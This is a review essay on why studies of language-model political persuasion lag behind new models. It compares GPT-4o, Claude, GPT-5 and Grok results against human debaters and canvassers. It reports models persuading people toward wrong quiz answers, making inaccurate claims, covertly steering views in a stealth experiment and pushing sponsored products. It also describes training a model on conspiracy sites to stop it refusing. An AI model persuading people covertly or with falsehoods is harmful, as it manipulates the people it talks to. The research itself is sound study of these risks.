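The team finished testing the new GPT-4o within 46 days of its release. They could do this because they were already running experiments when it came out, and they had designed the last of the three to compare models that companies had already trained. Analysis and writing took another 67 days. The remaining 139 days, more than half of the total, passed between the preprint and the journal article, and OpenAI released GPT-5 during that time.

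GPT-4o's age on publication day depends on the version. The March 2025 version was 252 days old. The experiment also used a version from 6 August 2024, which was 485 days old. Counting from the first release of GPT-4o, in May 2024, gives 570 days.

An article's descriptions of models can also go out of date. A week after the study was published, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in *Nature*, described GPT-4o and Grok-3 as "state-of-the-art proprietary models", in contrast to small open models. That was reasonable when the experiment took place, but by December GPT-5 had been out for about four months.

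### What happens during peer review

Journals use those months partly to have papers reviewed. The *Peer Review File* for Lin and colleagues' article, for example, contains comments from three referees. The referees discuss two sets of conversations, one about the 2024 presidential election with more than 2,000 participants and one about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics with about 500.

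One referee found the approach "a bit narrow", although the authors had used GPT-4o and other systems. The referee wrote that they should compare a wider range of models if they wanted to draw conclusions about language models as a class. The referee also asked for experiments that varied the persuasion strategy and for a test of whether people would act on their new opinions. A second referee praised the checks with various frontier models, and the third recommended publication with minor changes.

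The published article also reports experiments around the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, which none of the referees mention. It isn't certain that the referees' requests led to these additions, but the published version covered three countries and included newer data than the version the referees discussed. Iacono also noticed that researchers had added fairly recent models to several journal articles during revision. Review can therefore update part of a study while the rest gets older.

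The study was published on 4 December 2025 (Nature Asia, 2025), the same day as the article in *Science*, when GPT-4o was 570 days old. GPT-5 was already out, so GPT-4o was at least 22 ECI points behind the best available model, twice the median gap that *Frontier Lag* reports at the time of testing. Most of GPT-4o's gap probably opened up after the American experiments, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of mid-2024, scores only two points more than GPT-4o.

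When a referee asks for more models, testing them makes the conclusion depend less on one model, but the new experiments may take months, and developers release more models in the meantime. If the authors refuse, the article appears sooner, but readers have less reason to think that its result applies to models other than GPT-4o.

### Why experiments with people are slow

A researcher can run a set of test questions on a new model in an afternoon, but an experiment with human participants first needs approval, often from more than one body. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* required approval from ethics committees at Oxford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and from a board at the AI Security Institute. There was good reason for this review, since the researchers planned to change the political opinions of thousands of people, sometimes with false information.

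Most of the researchers also preregister their experiments, which means they publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any data. This prevents them from searching the results for an effect and then claiming to have expected it, but it also makes it harder to replace a model halfway through, unless the plan allows for it. Planning a series of short experiments makes it easier to switch to a newer model between them. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered each of their four 2026 experiments separately, and their models included both Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6.

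Recruitment takes longer when the study also needs human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues wanted about 1,000 completed conversations for each group of persuaders. They ran a four-round tournament to find talented members of the public, and recruited champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Each conversation needed two people online at the same time, so the researchers opened the experiment for four hours a day. The fieldwork lasted almost seven months. The team posted the preprint 34 days after it ended, so writing added very little to the model's age.

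Some experiments also have to wait for earlier ones, however large the budget. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* used 56,283 conversations from its first experiment to train the model that picked the most persuasive replies in the later ones. In their second 2026 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues based the AI's speed limit on how fast the debaters had typed in the first.

Posting a preprint avoids the wait for peer review and journal production. That wait took up 139 of 252 days for *The Levers of Political Persuasion* and 14 of 26 months for Salvi and colleagues. But readers of a preprint may be relying on an analysis that nobody outside the team has checked. Posting quickly also can't make up for starting with an old model, as Iacono's three preprints show.

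Laboratory reports can appear even sooner, because a developer has access to its own model before anyone else and can recruit participants early enough to publish results on release day. The only laboratory report among Iacono's 40 records appeared 49 days after its model, but one report is too few to establish what is typical. Recruiting participants still takes time, and the company decides which results to publish. Julia Powles, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Axios that peer-reviewed studies are needed because "the only checks on AI system development are internal to the firms themselves".

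Neither kind of publication can shorten the wait to find out whether an effect lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues ran their follow-up survey in September 2026 and could not add the results to the preprint until November. When a team checks whether people still hold an opinion ten months later, the model it tested is at least ten months old by the time it has the results.

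## Whether newer models change more minds

Using an old model weakens a persuasion study only if a newer one would have given a different result. Few researchers have checked this by testing older and newer models in the same experiment. In one early test, each generation of models was more persuasive than the last, but later experiments don't settle whether that still holds.

### Three generations of Claude

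Anthropic published the early test in April 2024. It covered three generations of Claude in two classes: small, cheap models (Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 3 Haiku) and larger ones (Claude 1.3, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus). Each model wrote arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims on subjects such as online moderation and ethics in space exploration. The researchers chose these subjects because few people have settled opinions about them. Participants rated a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument and rated the claim again. Three people read each argument, and a model's score was the average change in rating.

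In both classes of model, each generation scored higher than the one before. This supports the view that persuasion evaluations go out of date, since anyone relying on Claude 1.3's score would have underestimated the persuasiveness of Claude 3 Opus, released about a year later.

The trend comes from five models made by one company, three successive larger models and two successive small ones. The error bars in Anthropic's chart cover one standard error in each direction, so they are about half as wide as a 95 per cent confidence interval. The generations differed in size, data and training, so the test can't show which of these caused the trend.

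No group rated the same claims twice without reading an argument. As a control, participants instead read arguments against plain facts, such as the freezing point of water, and barely changed their ratings. They may still have changed their ratings on the open questions partly to please the researchers. That would probably raise every model's score by a similar amount, so the size of the effects is more doubtful than the ranking of the models.

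Repeating the test for every release would be expensive. Anthropic tried to replace the human raters with models, but the models' scores did not match human judgements well.

### What size adds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, asked the narrower question of whether a model becomes more persuasive when it gets larger and its training stays the same. This is the journal version of the preprint that predicted a limit to how much size could add. The researchers gave all the open models in their set of 24 the same further training, then asked 25,982 American adults for their opinion on one of ten policy issues. Most participants first read one of 720 messages written by the models.

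A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.77 percentage points. Each increase of one unit in the natural logarithm of the number of parameters added 1.26 points. A tenfold increase in size is about 2.3 such units, so it added

$$1.26 \times \ln 10 \approx 2.9$$

points. The gains seem to shrink at the top of the range, however. Qwen1.5-7B, with 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo, which are probably at least forty times larger.

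The researchers then tried several other curves, and the one that fitted best flattens faster than the logarithmic one. According to this curve, compared with a model with 300 billion parameters, one with 3 trillion would gain less than 1 point and one with 30 trillion would gain 1.25. The logarithmic curve implies gains of 2.9 and 5.8. The data hardly distinguish the two curves. When the researchers predicted each model's result from the others, the average error was 1.40 for the flatter curve and 1.47 for the logarithmic one. The near-tie between small and large models is therefore better established than the forecast of less than 1 point.

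Of the possible reasons larger models did better, only task completion, the measure behind the predicted ceiling, predicted which models were persuasive. Message length, readability, and moral or emotional language did not. Models that scored 2 or less out of 3 on task completion persuaded nobody. The best models of 2024 already had the top score, so increases in model size alone should not quickly make their single-message results out of date.

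This is compatible with Anthropic's rising scores, because Anthropic compared whole releases, and a new model can be trained quite differently from the old one without being any larger. Hackenburg and colleagues deliberately removed such differences in training from the open models.

### Why results from different studies don't line up

It is hard to identify a trend by putting the results of many studies in order of model date. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) converted 12 comparisons between a model and human persuaders, drawn from seven studies, to a common unit. It estimated that about 76 per cent of the variation in the results came from real differences between the studies rather than chance.

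In the collected studies, every result for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 comes from a short written message, and every result for Claude comes from a conversation. A trend from the oldest models to the newest would therefore partly reflect the difference between reading a message and having a conversation. The studies also used different outcomes, including agreement with a policy, readers' ratings of how effective a message seemed, and, in one study, how often people followed a persuader's advice in a quiz. The model, the format and the subject together explained most of the variation between studies, but 12 results are too few to separate their contributions.

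It can be unclear even which model a study tested. Chen and colleagues say their earlier study tested Claude 3.5, but Hölbling and colleagues list it under Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The audience can matter as much as the model. In that earlier study, a campaign advertisement against a higher minimum wage had an effect of 9.7 percentage points. To reuse that figure for a new group of participants, Chen and colleagues gave more weight to people in the old sample who resembled the new group, and the estimate fell to 5.9 points. This 3.8-point drop is larger than many of the differences between models tested side by side.

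The choice of measure can also create a difference. In an August 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, conversations about the minimum wage moved people by 0.52 points on a five-point scale, and those about immigration moved them by 0.57. But when measured by the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side, the effects were 13.6 and 20.3 percentage points. The second measure depends on how many people start close enough to the dividing line to cross it.

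### Nineteen models and 707 issues

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* dealt with many of these problems by using one scale and one pool of eight strategies for 19 models. Its UK participants discussed 707 issues in total, so the results depend little on any single topic. The researchers gave most of the open models identical further training on 100,000 example conversations, but tested the developers' own models, such as GPT-4o and Grok-3, as released. They measured model size by compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in a model's initial training.

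Across all the models, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with an extra 1.59 percentage points of persuasive effect (95 per cent range 1.07 to 2.13). The gain was 1.83 points for the identically trained models, but only 0.32 for the developers' models (range −1.18 to 1.85). More compute therefore helps when training stays the same, but differences in training can hide that advantage among the products people use.

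Size predicts the result badly for four of those products. The predicted gains in the table are based on the overall trend of 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, starting from the August version of GPT-4o. The compute figures are outside estimates.

| Model | Compute, relative to GPT-4o | Predicted gain | Measured effect | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 1 | – | 8.62 | – |
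| Grok-3 | about 12 | 1.7 | 9.05 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 5.5 | 1.2 | 10.51 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 1 | 0 | 11.76 | 3.1 |

In a direct comparison in the third experiment, the newer version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the older one. That is more than the 3.19 points the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. So a figure for "GPT-4o" could be out of date within a year.

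The comparison shows that a newer version of a model can be much more persuasive than an older one, but a single pair of versions can't show that newer versions usually are. OpenAI has not explained which part of the new training made GPT-4o more persuasive, and another update could reduce the effect.

### Training an old model to persuade

The same team also tried to make models more persuasive. Their most successful method was to have a second model pick each reply from several candidates. This added 2.32 points to the effect of two open Llama models, which averaged 7.3 points without it. The preprint of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports the smaller model's improvement as roughly 6 to 9 points. Training the Llama models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

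For the developers' models, choosing among candidate replies added 0.63 points on average. The researchers suspect that these models produce candidates too similar for the choice to matter much. Commercial models seem to gain less from this method, but an old result for a small open model may be a poor guide to how persuasive someone could later make that model.

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) got a different result when they trained a model by imitation. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conspiracy websites, which stopped it refusing to write persuasively. They then trained it on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments, all from the data Anthropic released with its 2024 test. In an experiment with 835 Americans, the second stage increased attitude change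 by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy-trained model. The last stage had no detectable further effect.

This supports the narrow conclusion that training on persuasive text can make a small model more persuasive, even when the text comes from a test of models that have since been replaced. The researchers did not compare successive releases of any model, so their results can't show how quickly persuasion findings go out of date.

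The numbers also warrant some caution because the team did not preregister the study, and GPT-4's texts were no more persuasive than neutral ones, unlike in most other experiments. A supplementary analysis put GPT-4 ahead of the neutral text at low, middle and high starting attitudes, which is hard to reconcile with the two groups' almost identical average changes.

### Facts, instructions and accuracy

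In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, instructions also affected how persuasive models were. Models told to use facts and evidence had an average effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Based on the overall trend between compute and persuasion, achieving the same gain with a larger model would take nearly thirty times as much compute. Models did worse than with the basic instruction when told to appeal to the listener's moral values or to use "deep canvassing", a method in which canvassers listen and exchange personal stories.

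When the researchers combined the most effective choices of model, instruction, training and personalisation, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. Personalisation, which meant telling the model about the person it was talking to, added only 0.43 points on average.

The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained much of the pattern. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, and among the developers' models the number of claims accounted for three-quarters of the variation in effects. If that holds for later models, a newer one should persuade better when it includes more information in its replies, regardless of its scores in mathematics or programming. Researchers could then also count claims between experiments, which is much cheaper than recruiting thousands of people.

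Newer models were sometimes less accurate than older ones. The March version of GPT-4o was newer and more persuasive than the August version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. In one experiment, more than 30 per cent of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, while the accuracy rate of GPT-3.5, a model over two years older, was about 13 points higher. Falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Estimates of persuasiveness and accuracy may therefore need to be updated separately, even if they came from the same old conversations.

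### Seven models in two waves

Chen and colleagues' two experiments come closest to a comparison of recent generations. The first wave, in August 2025, had 12,988 participants and used four models: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. The second wave, in November, had 6,157 participants. The team kept Grok 4 and replaced the other three models with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.

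Participants in the first wave discussed one of two American policies with a chatbot, which argued either against raising the federal minimum wage from \$7.25 to \$15 an hour or for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. The control group mostly watched an unrelated video. The main measure was the percentage-point change in the share of people on the chatbot's side.

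The chatbots' average effect on people's views was 20.3 points on immigration, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement, and 13.6 points on the minimum wage. The comparison with an advertisement was weaker on the minimum wage because, due to a technical fault, participants saw a blank page instead of the video. The team moved those participants to the control group and used the reweighted estimate of 5.9 points from their earlier study as the advertisement's effect.

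The chatbots also had more time. The immigration advertisement lasted 43 seconds, while a conversation could last 500 seconds, and the chatbot typically wrote 614 words. The comparison is still useful for deciding how to spend a campaign budget, since real advertisements are short. But it can't show that newer models argue better than older ones, because some of the advantage may come from having a conversation at all.

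Chen and colleagues base their inference that newer models persuade better partly on a comparison with their earlier study. But they didn't include the older Claude from that study in either wave, so the inference depends on comparing two studies with different participants. They did more than most researchers to adjust for this difference.

Claude came first in both waves. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted opinion by an average of 18.7 points across the two policies, compared with 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. The direction of the argument made a bigger difference than the model, which an average across both directions hides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised support for lower college fees by 31.4 points among opponents, but increased opposition by only 7.1 points among supporters. Participants had chosen their own starting side, so the gap may come from the kind of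 people on each side, the arguments available or the model itself.

### An instruction that helps Claude and hurts GPT

In both waves, half the chatbots received a plain instruction to persuade and half received the facts-and-evidence instruction from *The Levers of Political Persuasion*. The effects below combine both policies and are in percentage points.

| Wave | Model | Plain instruction | Facts and evidence | Difference |
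|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| August | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| August | GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| August | Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| November | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| November | Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| November | GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |
| November | Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |

The gains for Claude in this table are small enough to be chance, but they are clearer on the five-point scale. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 argued against the minimum wage increase, its effect was 0.56 points with the plain instruction and 0.82 with the other. The fall for GPT appears in both waves and on both measures.

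GPT-5 has a higher estimate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the plain instruction, but the lowest of the four models with the facts-and-evidence instruction. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the estimate rises with the plain instruction and falls with the other, so a laboratory that tested both models with only one prompt could report progress or decline depending on which prompt it picked.

In the older experiments, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were most persuasive when instructed to use facts and evidence. The data can't show whether the result differed for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 because the models had changed or because one study covered 707 issues in Britain and the other covered two in the United States. Either way, a finding about which prompt works best may not carry over to the next model, even one from the same company.

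Chen and colleagues looked for a cause in the text of 4,790 conversations. With the plain instruction, GPT-5 often urged people to do something, such as sign a petition or call a representative. These appeals were associated with larger changes in attitude, but citing sources and numbers was not. This doesn't prove that the appeals changed anyone's mind, because a chatbot may well start suggesting petitions once the other person has begun to agree.

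### Grok 4 as an anchor

Researchers tested Grok 4 in both waves, so it can serve as an anchor model, which is a model kept unchanged across rounds of testing so that the rounds can be compared. If the November participants were harder to persuade, Grok 4's effect should fall along with the other models' effects. A newer Claude's lead over Grok 4 is therefore a fairer measure of progress than that Claude's raw score.

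On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4 had an effect of 15.9 points in August and Grok 4 one of 12.7, a lead of 3.2. In November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 16.7 and Grok 4 had 10.7, a lead of 6.0. The change in the lead is

$$(16.7 - 10.7) - (15.9 - 12.7) = 2.8$$

percentage points. Each of the four estimates has its own standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved it. If the errors are independent, they combine to

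$$\sqrt{1.4^2 + 1.4^2 + 1.2^2 + 1.1^2} \approx 2.6$$

A 95 per cent range, about two standard errors either way, runs from roughly −2 to 8 points. The data are compatible with a small loss, no gain or a considerable improvement, so they don't establish that the newer Claude persuades better on this issue.

Of the 2.8 points, only 0.8 come from a rise in Claude's effect, and the other 2.0 come from a fall in Grok 4's. If Grok 4's November result was low by chance, every newer model would appear to have improved by comparison, as all three newer models do.

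| Family | Lead over Grok 4, August | Lead over Grok 4, November | Change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | 3.2 | 6.0 | +2.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 | −1.0 | 3.8 | +4.8 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 | 1.4 | 2.9 | +1.5 | 2.6 |

These three changes aren't independent, since they all depend on the same two estimates for Grok 4. Their average is 3.0 points, with a standard error of about 2.1, so its 95% interval also includes zero.

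The errors are approximate because models in the same wave share a control group. Chance variation in that group shifts the effects of Claude and Grok 4 by the same amount, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Accounting for this would bring the standard error for Claude closer to 2 points, which is still too large to establish a gain of 2.8.

A more serious problem is that the waves differed in more than their models. In August, everyone who discussed the minimum wage heard arguments against raising it. In November, people heard arguments for the side they disagreed with, and the survey did not let them start out neutral. The November participants were also different people, about three years older on average. Using only the November conversations that argued against the increase again gives a change of 2.8 points, but those participants had all initially supported the increase,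 while the August group had mixed views. An anchor can correct for an audience that is generally harder to persuade, but not for one that responds differently to Claude and Grok.

The immigration results look more like progress. When arguing for the lower college fees, Claude led Grok 4 by 3.6 points in August and 12.3 in November, an increase of 8.7 points with a standard error of about 3.7. But the November group consisted only of people who had opposed the policy, so Claude may have been especially good at persuading opponents all along. This is also the most striking of several possible comparisons, so it would be unwise to rely on it alone.

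A better design would have kept Claude Sonnet 4 in the November wave and compared the two Claude models directly, without an anchor. With the design used, the standard error would have to fall to about 1 point for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.8 points, which would take more than six times as many participants. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested several recent models in 2026, but they designed those experiments mainly to compare AI with expert humans.

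### From attitudes to actions and everyday use

Even if newer models are shown to change attitudes more, they might not make people more likely to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* tested five models in three types of conversation and measured both support for a petition and actual signatures. Across the 15 combinations, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signatures was 0.05. With so few combinations, the data are still consistent with a true correlation of about 0.5, so attitudes and actions may still be related, but a ranking of models by attitude change can't substitute for a ranking by signatures.

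In the first of the two experiments, the facts-and-evidence instruction raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but made no clear difference to the number of signatures. In the second, it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign, adding 16.2 percentage points, while a combination of all the strategies added 23.7. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

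In everyday use, persuasion also depends on the subject coming up. During the eight-week experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, only a third of the people assigned to the covert chatbot had seen it mention universal basic income after five weeks. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the platform, which raised the share to 60 per cent by the end. A more persuasive model would have had no more effect on the other 40 per cent. When the researchers paid participants in a side experiment to discuss social media with a chatbot that had similar covert instructions, attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the main effect. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the topics differed.

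## How the comparison with human persuaders changed

In 2023, studies usually found that language models wrote about as persuasively as people. By mid-2026, AI had out-persuaded world-champion debaters in a large experiment. Over the same years, researchers also changed the human opponents, the tasks and the rules, so better models may not be the only reason for the different results.

### From parity to a lead over online workers

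The early comparisons mostly used short written messages. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) summarises several of them. GPT-3's messages about policy changed opinions roughly as much as messages written by people, and its news articles were nearly as persuasive as those of professional propagandists. Anthropic's 2024 test also found no significant difference in persuasiveness between Claude 3 Opus and human writers. But a debating system from 2021 did worse than skilled human debaters.

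*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on live debates, most of which took place between December 2023 and February 2024. It had 900 American participants and 600 debates on 30 questions, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against GPT-4 or another participant. In half the debates, the opponent received facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation.

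When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent were 81.2 per cent higher than in an ordinary debate between two people. Salvi and colleagues convert this into a share of the cases where one opponent was more persuasive than the other:

$$\frac{1.812}{1 + 1.812} \approx 0.644$$

When GPT-4 had personal facts about its opponent, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64.4 per cent of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, its odds of persuading were 21.9 per cent higher than a human's, which converts to 55 per cent, with a 95 per cent range from about 46 to 64 per cent. That range includes parity, which is how people often cite the result, but it also includes a lead almost as large as the one GPT-4 had with personal facts.

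One of the article's conclusions was that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal facts than without them. Sixteen months later, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that they had made a calculation error and that the difference was not significant (P = 0.07 instead of 0.04). The error was unrelated to GPT-4's age, so a reader who checked only whether the model was still current would have missed it.

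The opponents in that experiment were ordinary online workers. Schoenegger and colleagues offered their human persuaders a bonus for being persuasive. Participants took a quiz for a reward while a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right or the wrong answer. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent of the answers right, and Claude moved that score further than humans did in both directions. Arguments for the right answers raised it to 82.4 per cent with Claude and 78.0 with humans, while arguments for the wrong ones lowered it to 55.1 per cent with Claude and 62.4 with humans.

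The team then tested DeepSeek v3, which came out six months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants went along with DeepSeek 62.6 per cent of the time and with humans 59.3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepSeek had a clear lead only when it argued for wrong answers. The human figures came from the first experiment, so this comparison is weaker. Still, arranged by model date, the two results would suggest that AI overtook humans in mid-2024 and had lost most of its lead by the end of the year.

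Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz. It was about 13 points on the first of ten questions and fell by about one point with each question after that. Participants who had stuck to a correct answer when Claude argued against it went along with Claude less often afterwards (60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6). The same experience with a human persuader made no detectable difference. Supporters of the human-limits view expect this loss of trust, which here took only a few minutes.

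### AI against champions and canvassers

These studies left open whether AI could beat people who are good at persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against successively stronger human opponents in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. They then had a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

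The persuading models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. In the policy conversations, all six received the facts-and-evidence instruction from *The Levers of Political Persuasion*.

The weakest human group was 132 randomly recruited online workers, with the same pay and bonus scheme as in Schoenegger and colleagues' study. Another 87 people were selected through a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the policy issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

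For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Human effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
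| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The first four rows use the same pooled estimate of the AI's effect, about 12.9 points, so the lead differs only because the human persuaders do. The last row uses a separate AI estimate from the second experiment, which is about a point higher. AI's lead was 3.6 points smaller over elite debaters than over random workers. The two versions of GPT-4o in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* differed by about the same amount. If a team reported only "AI's lead over humans", changing the people could therefore affect its result as much as changing the model.

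No individual human did better than the AI. The best human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points. Coaching added only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The AI's lead over humans was significant on all ten policies, ranging from 3.0 points to 9.6.

AI does not seem to have become much more persuasive between the two studies. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved British participants by 11.76 points on the same kind of scale. A year later, the figure for a group of mostly newer models was 12.9. The comparison is rough because the later study had longer conversations and covered ten issues instead of 707. The main change in 2026 was that a study compared AI with experts.

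In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm, AppcoUK, tried to persuade people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. In the figures the team first published, the canvassers increased donations by 6.4 pence compared with the control group, and Claude increased them by 17.2 pence, a lead of 10.8 pence.

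The June version of the paper described the AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers, and the abstract of the November revision says more than three times. Neither ratio is very reliable, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 0 to 12.8 pence, and if it was close to zero, a small change in it would change the ratio greatly. The AI's lead in pence is a safer figure. The stakes were also very small, and the canvassers had to make their appeal by typing.

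### Whether the later models did better

The ranking of models in the 2026 study only weakly supports the idea that newer models persuade better. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, lists Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 as the strongest, followed by the models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, but the ranking is consistent with the paper. Hackenburg and colleagues describe Opus 4.6 as consistently the best performer, which is why they used it in the donation experiment. Claude also came first in both of Chen and colleagues' experiments.

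This order is more closely related to who developed each model than to when it was released. Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, finished ahead of GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, both from 2026.

The newer of the two Claude models did rank higher. However, Anthropic had not yet released Opus 4.6 when the fieldwork began, and the experiments used different sets of models, so the two didn't face the same participants throughout. Clark gives the order but not the size of the differences, so it is unclear whether a year of development added 3 points or less than one.

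*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how well five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, could steer people towards sponsored e-books. With a chatbot told to persuade, 61.2 per cent of participants chose a sponsored book, compared with 22.4 per cent of those who used an ordinary search page. The five models did not differ significantly, but each had only about 80 participants in each of the four chatbot conditions, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 10 points between two models. It also had no human salespeople, and a good bookseller is much harder to beat than a search page.

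### Speed, length and the number of claims

Release dates explain little of AI's lead over the debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that AI led because it wrote so much. In the first experiment, its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds.

The second experiment tested this by limiting some of the AI persuaders to human speed and length, about 51 words and 92 seconds per reply. The AI's lead over coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95 per cent range −1.7 to 1.6). Participants rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but found it more human-like.

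The restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. In the first two experiments, the logarithm of the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across the groups of humans and AI. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasive effect between AI and humans.

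A sceptic would doubt that this means only claims matter, and the study's own numbers give some support to that doubt.

Coaching raised the number of claims debaters made per conversation by about 1.6, or 54 per cent, which implies an increase from roughly 3.0 to 4.6. The restricted AI made about 12 claims, more than twice as many as the coached debaters, but was no more persuasive. Either a champion's claims are more persuasive, or something else about length and speed matters as well. The experiment changed all of these together, so it can't separate their effects.

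The same figures give a rough idea of how much a wordier model could gain. The unrestricted AI made about three times as many claims as the restricted one and had an effect 4.2 points larger. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the number of claims is then worth

$$\frac{4.2}{\log_2(37/12)} \approx 2.6$$

points. At about 300 words a reply, a typical six-turn conversation already contains nearly 1,800 words from the AI. Doubling that would give the participant some 3,500 words to read, which takes about a quarter of an hour at an ordinary pace, longer than the whole conversation lasted. A future model could pack its claims into fewer words, but it can't make people read faster. On this point the evidence favours the human-limits view.

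Differences in length may also help explain the older results. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and the humans wrote more than it did. GPT-4 did not clearly win when it had no personal facts about its opponent, but that may be due as much to this instruction as to the model. In Schoenegger and colleagues' quiz, Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans 14, and Claude won. DeepSeek fits the pattern less well, because it wrote 51 words per question but had no clear overall lead.

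Readers of an old study may find it more useful to know how much each side wrote than which model was used. A lead of 4.6 points is specific to the models, debaters and issues tested. The finding that AI gains from writing far more than a person can type in the same time should last longer, since new models don't change how fast people type. It still needs checking on new models, given GPT-5's weak results with the facts-and-evidence instruction.

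AI's lead may not hold outside a chat window, either. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. The debaters had spent hours preparing material that they then had to retype at 34 words a minute. A campaign worker could paste in a prepared answer, and people talk several times faster than the debaters typed. Nobody in these experiments spoke aloud, so it is unknown how much of the lead would remain in a conversation on a doorstep.

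### What remains after several months

By the follow-up survey, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. If both faded in the same proportion, AI's lead of 4.6 points over the elite debaters would have shrunk to about 0.7. When the researchers gave participants from the donation experiment another £1, they could no longer detect any effect on how much people gave.

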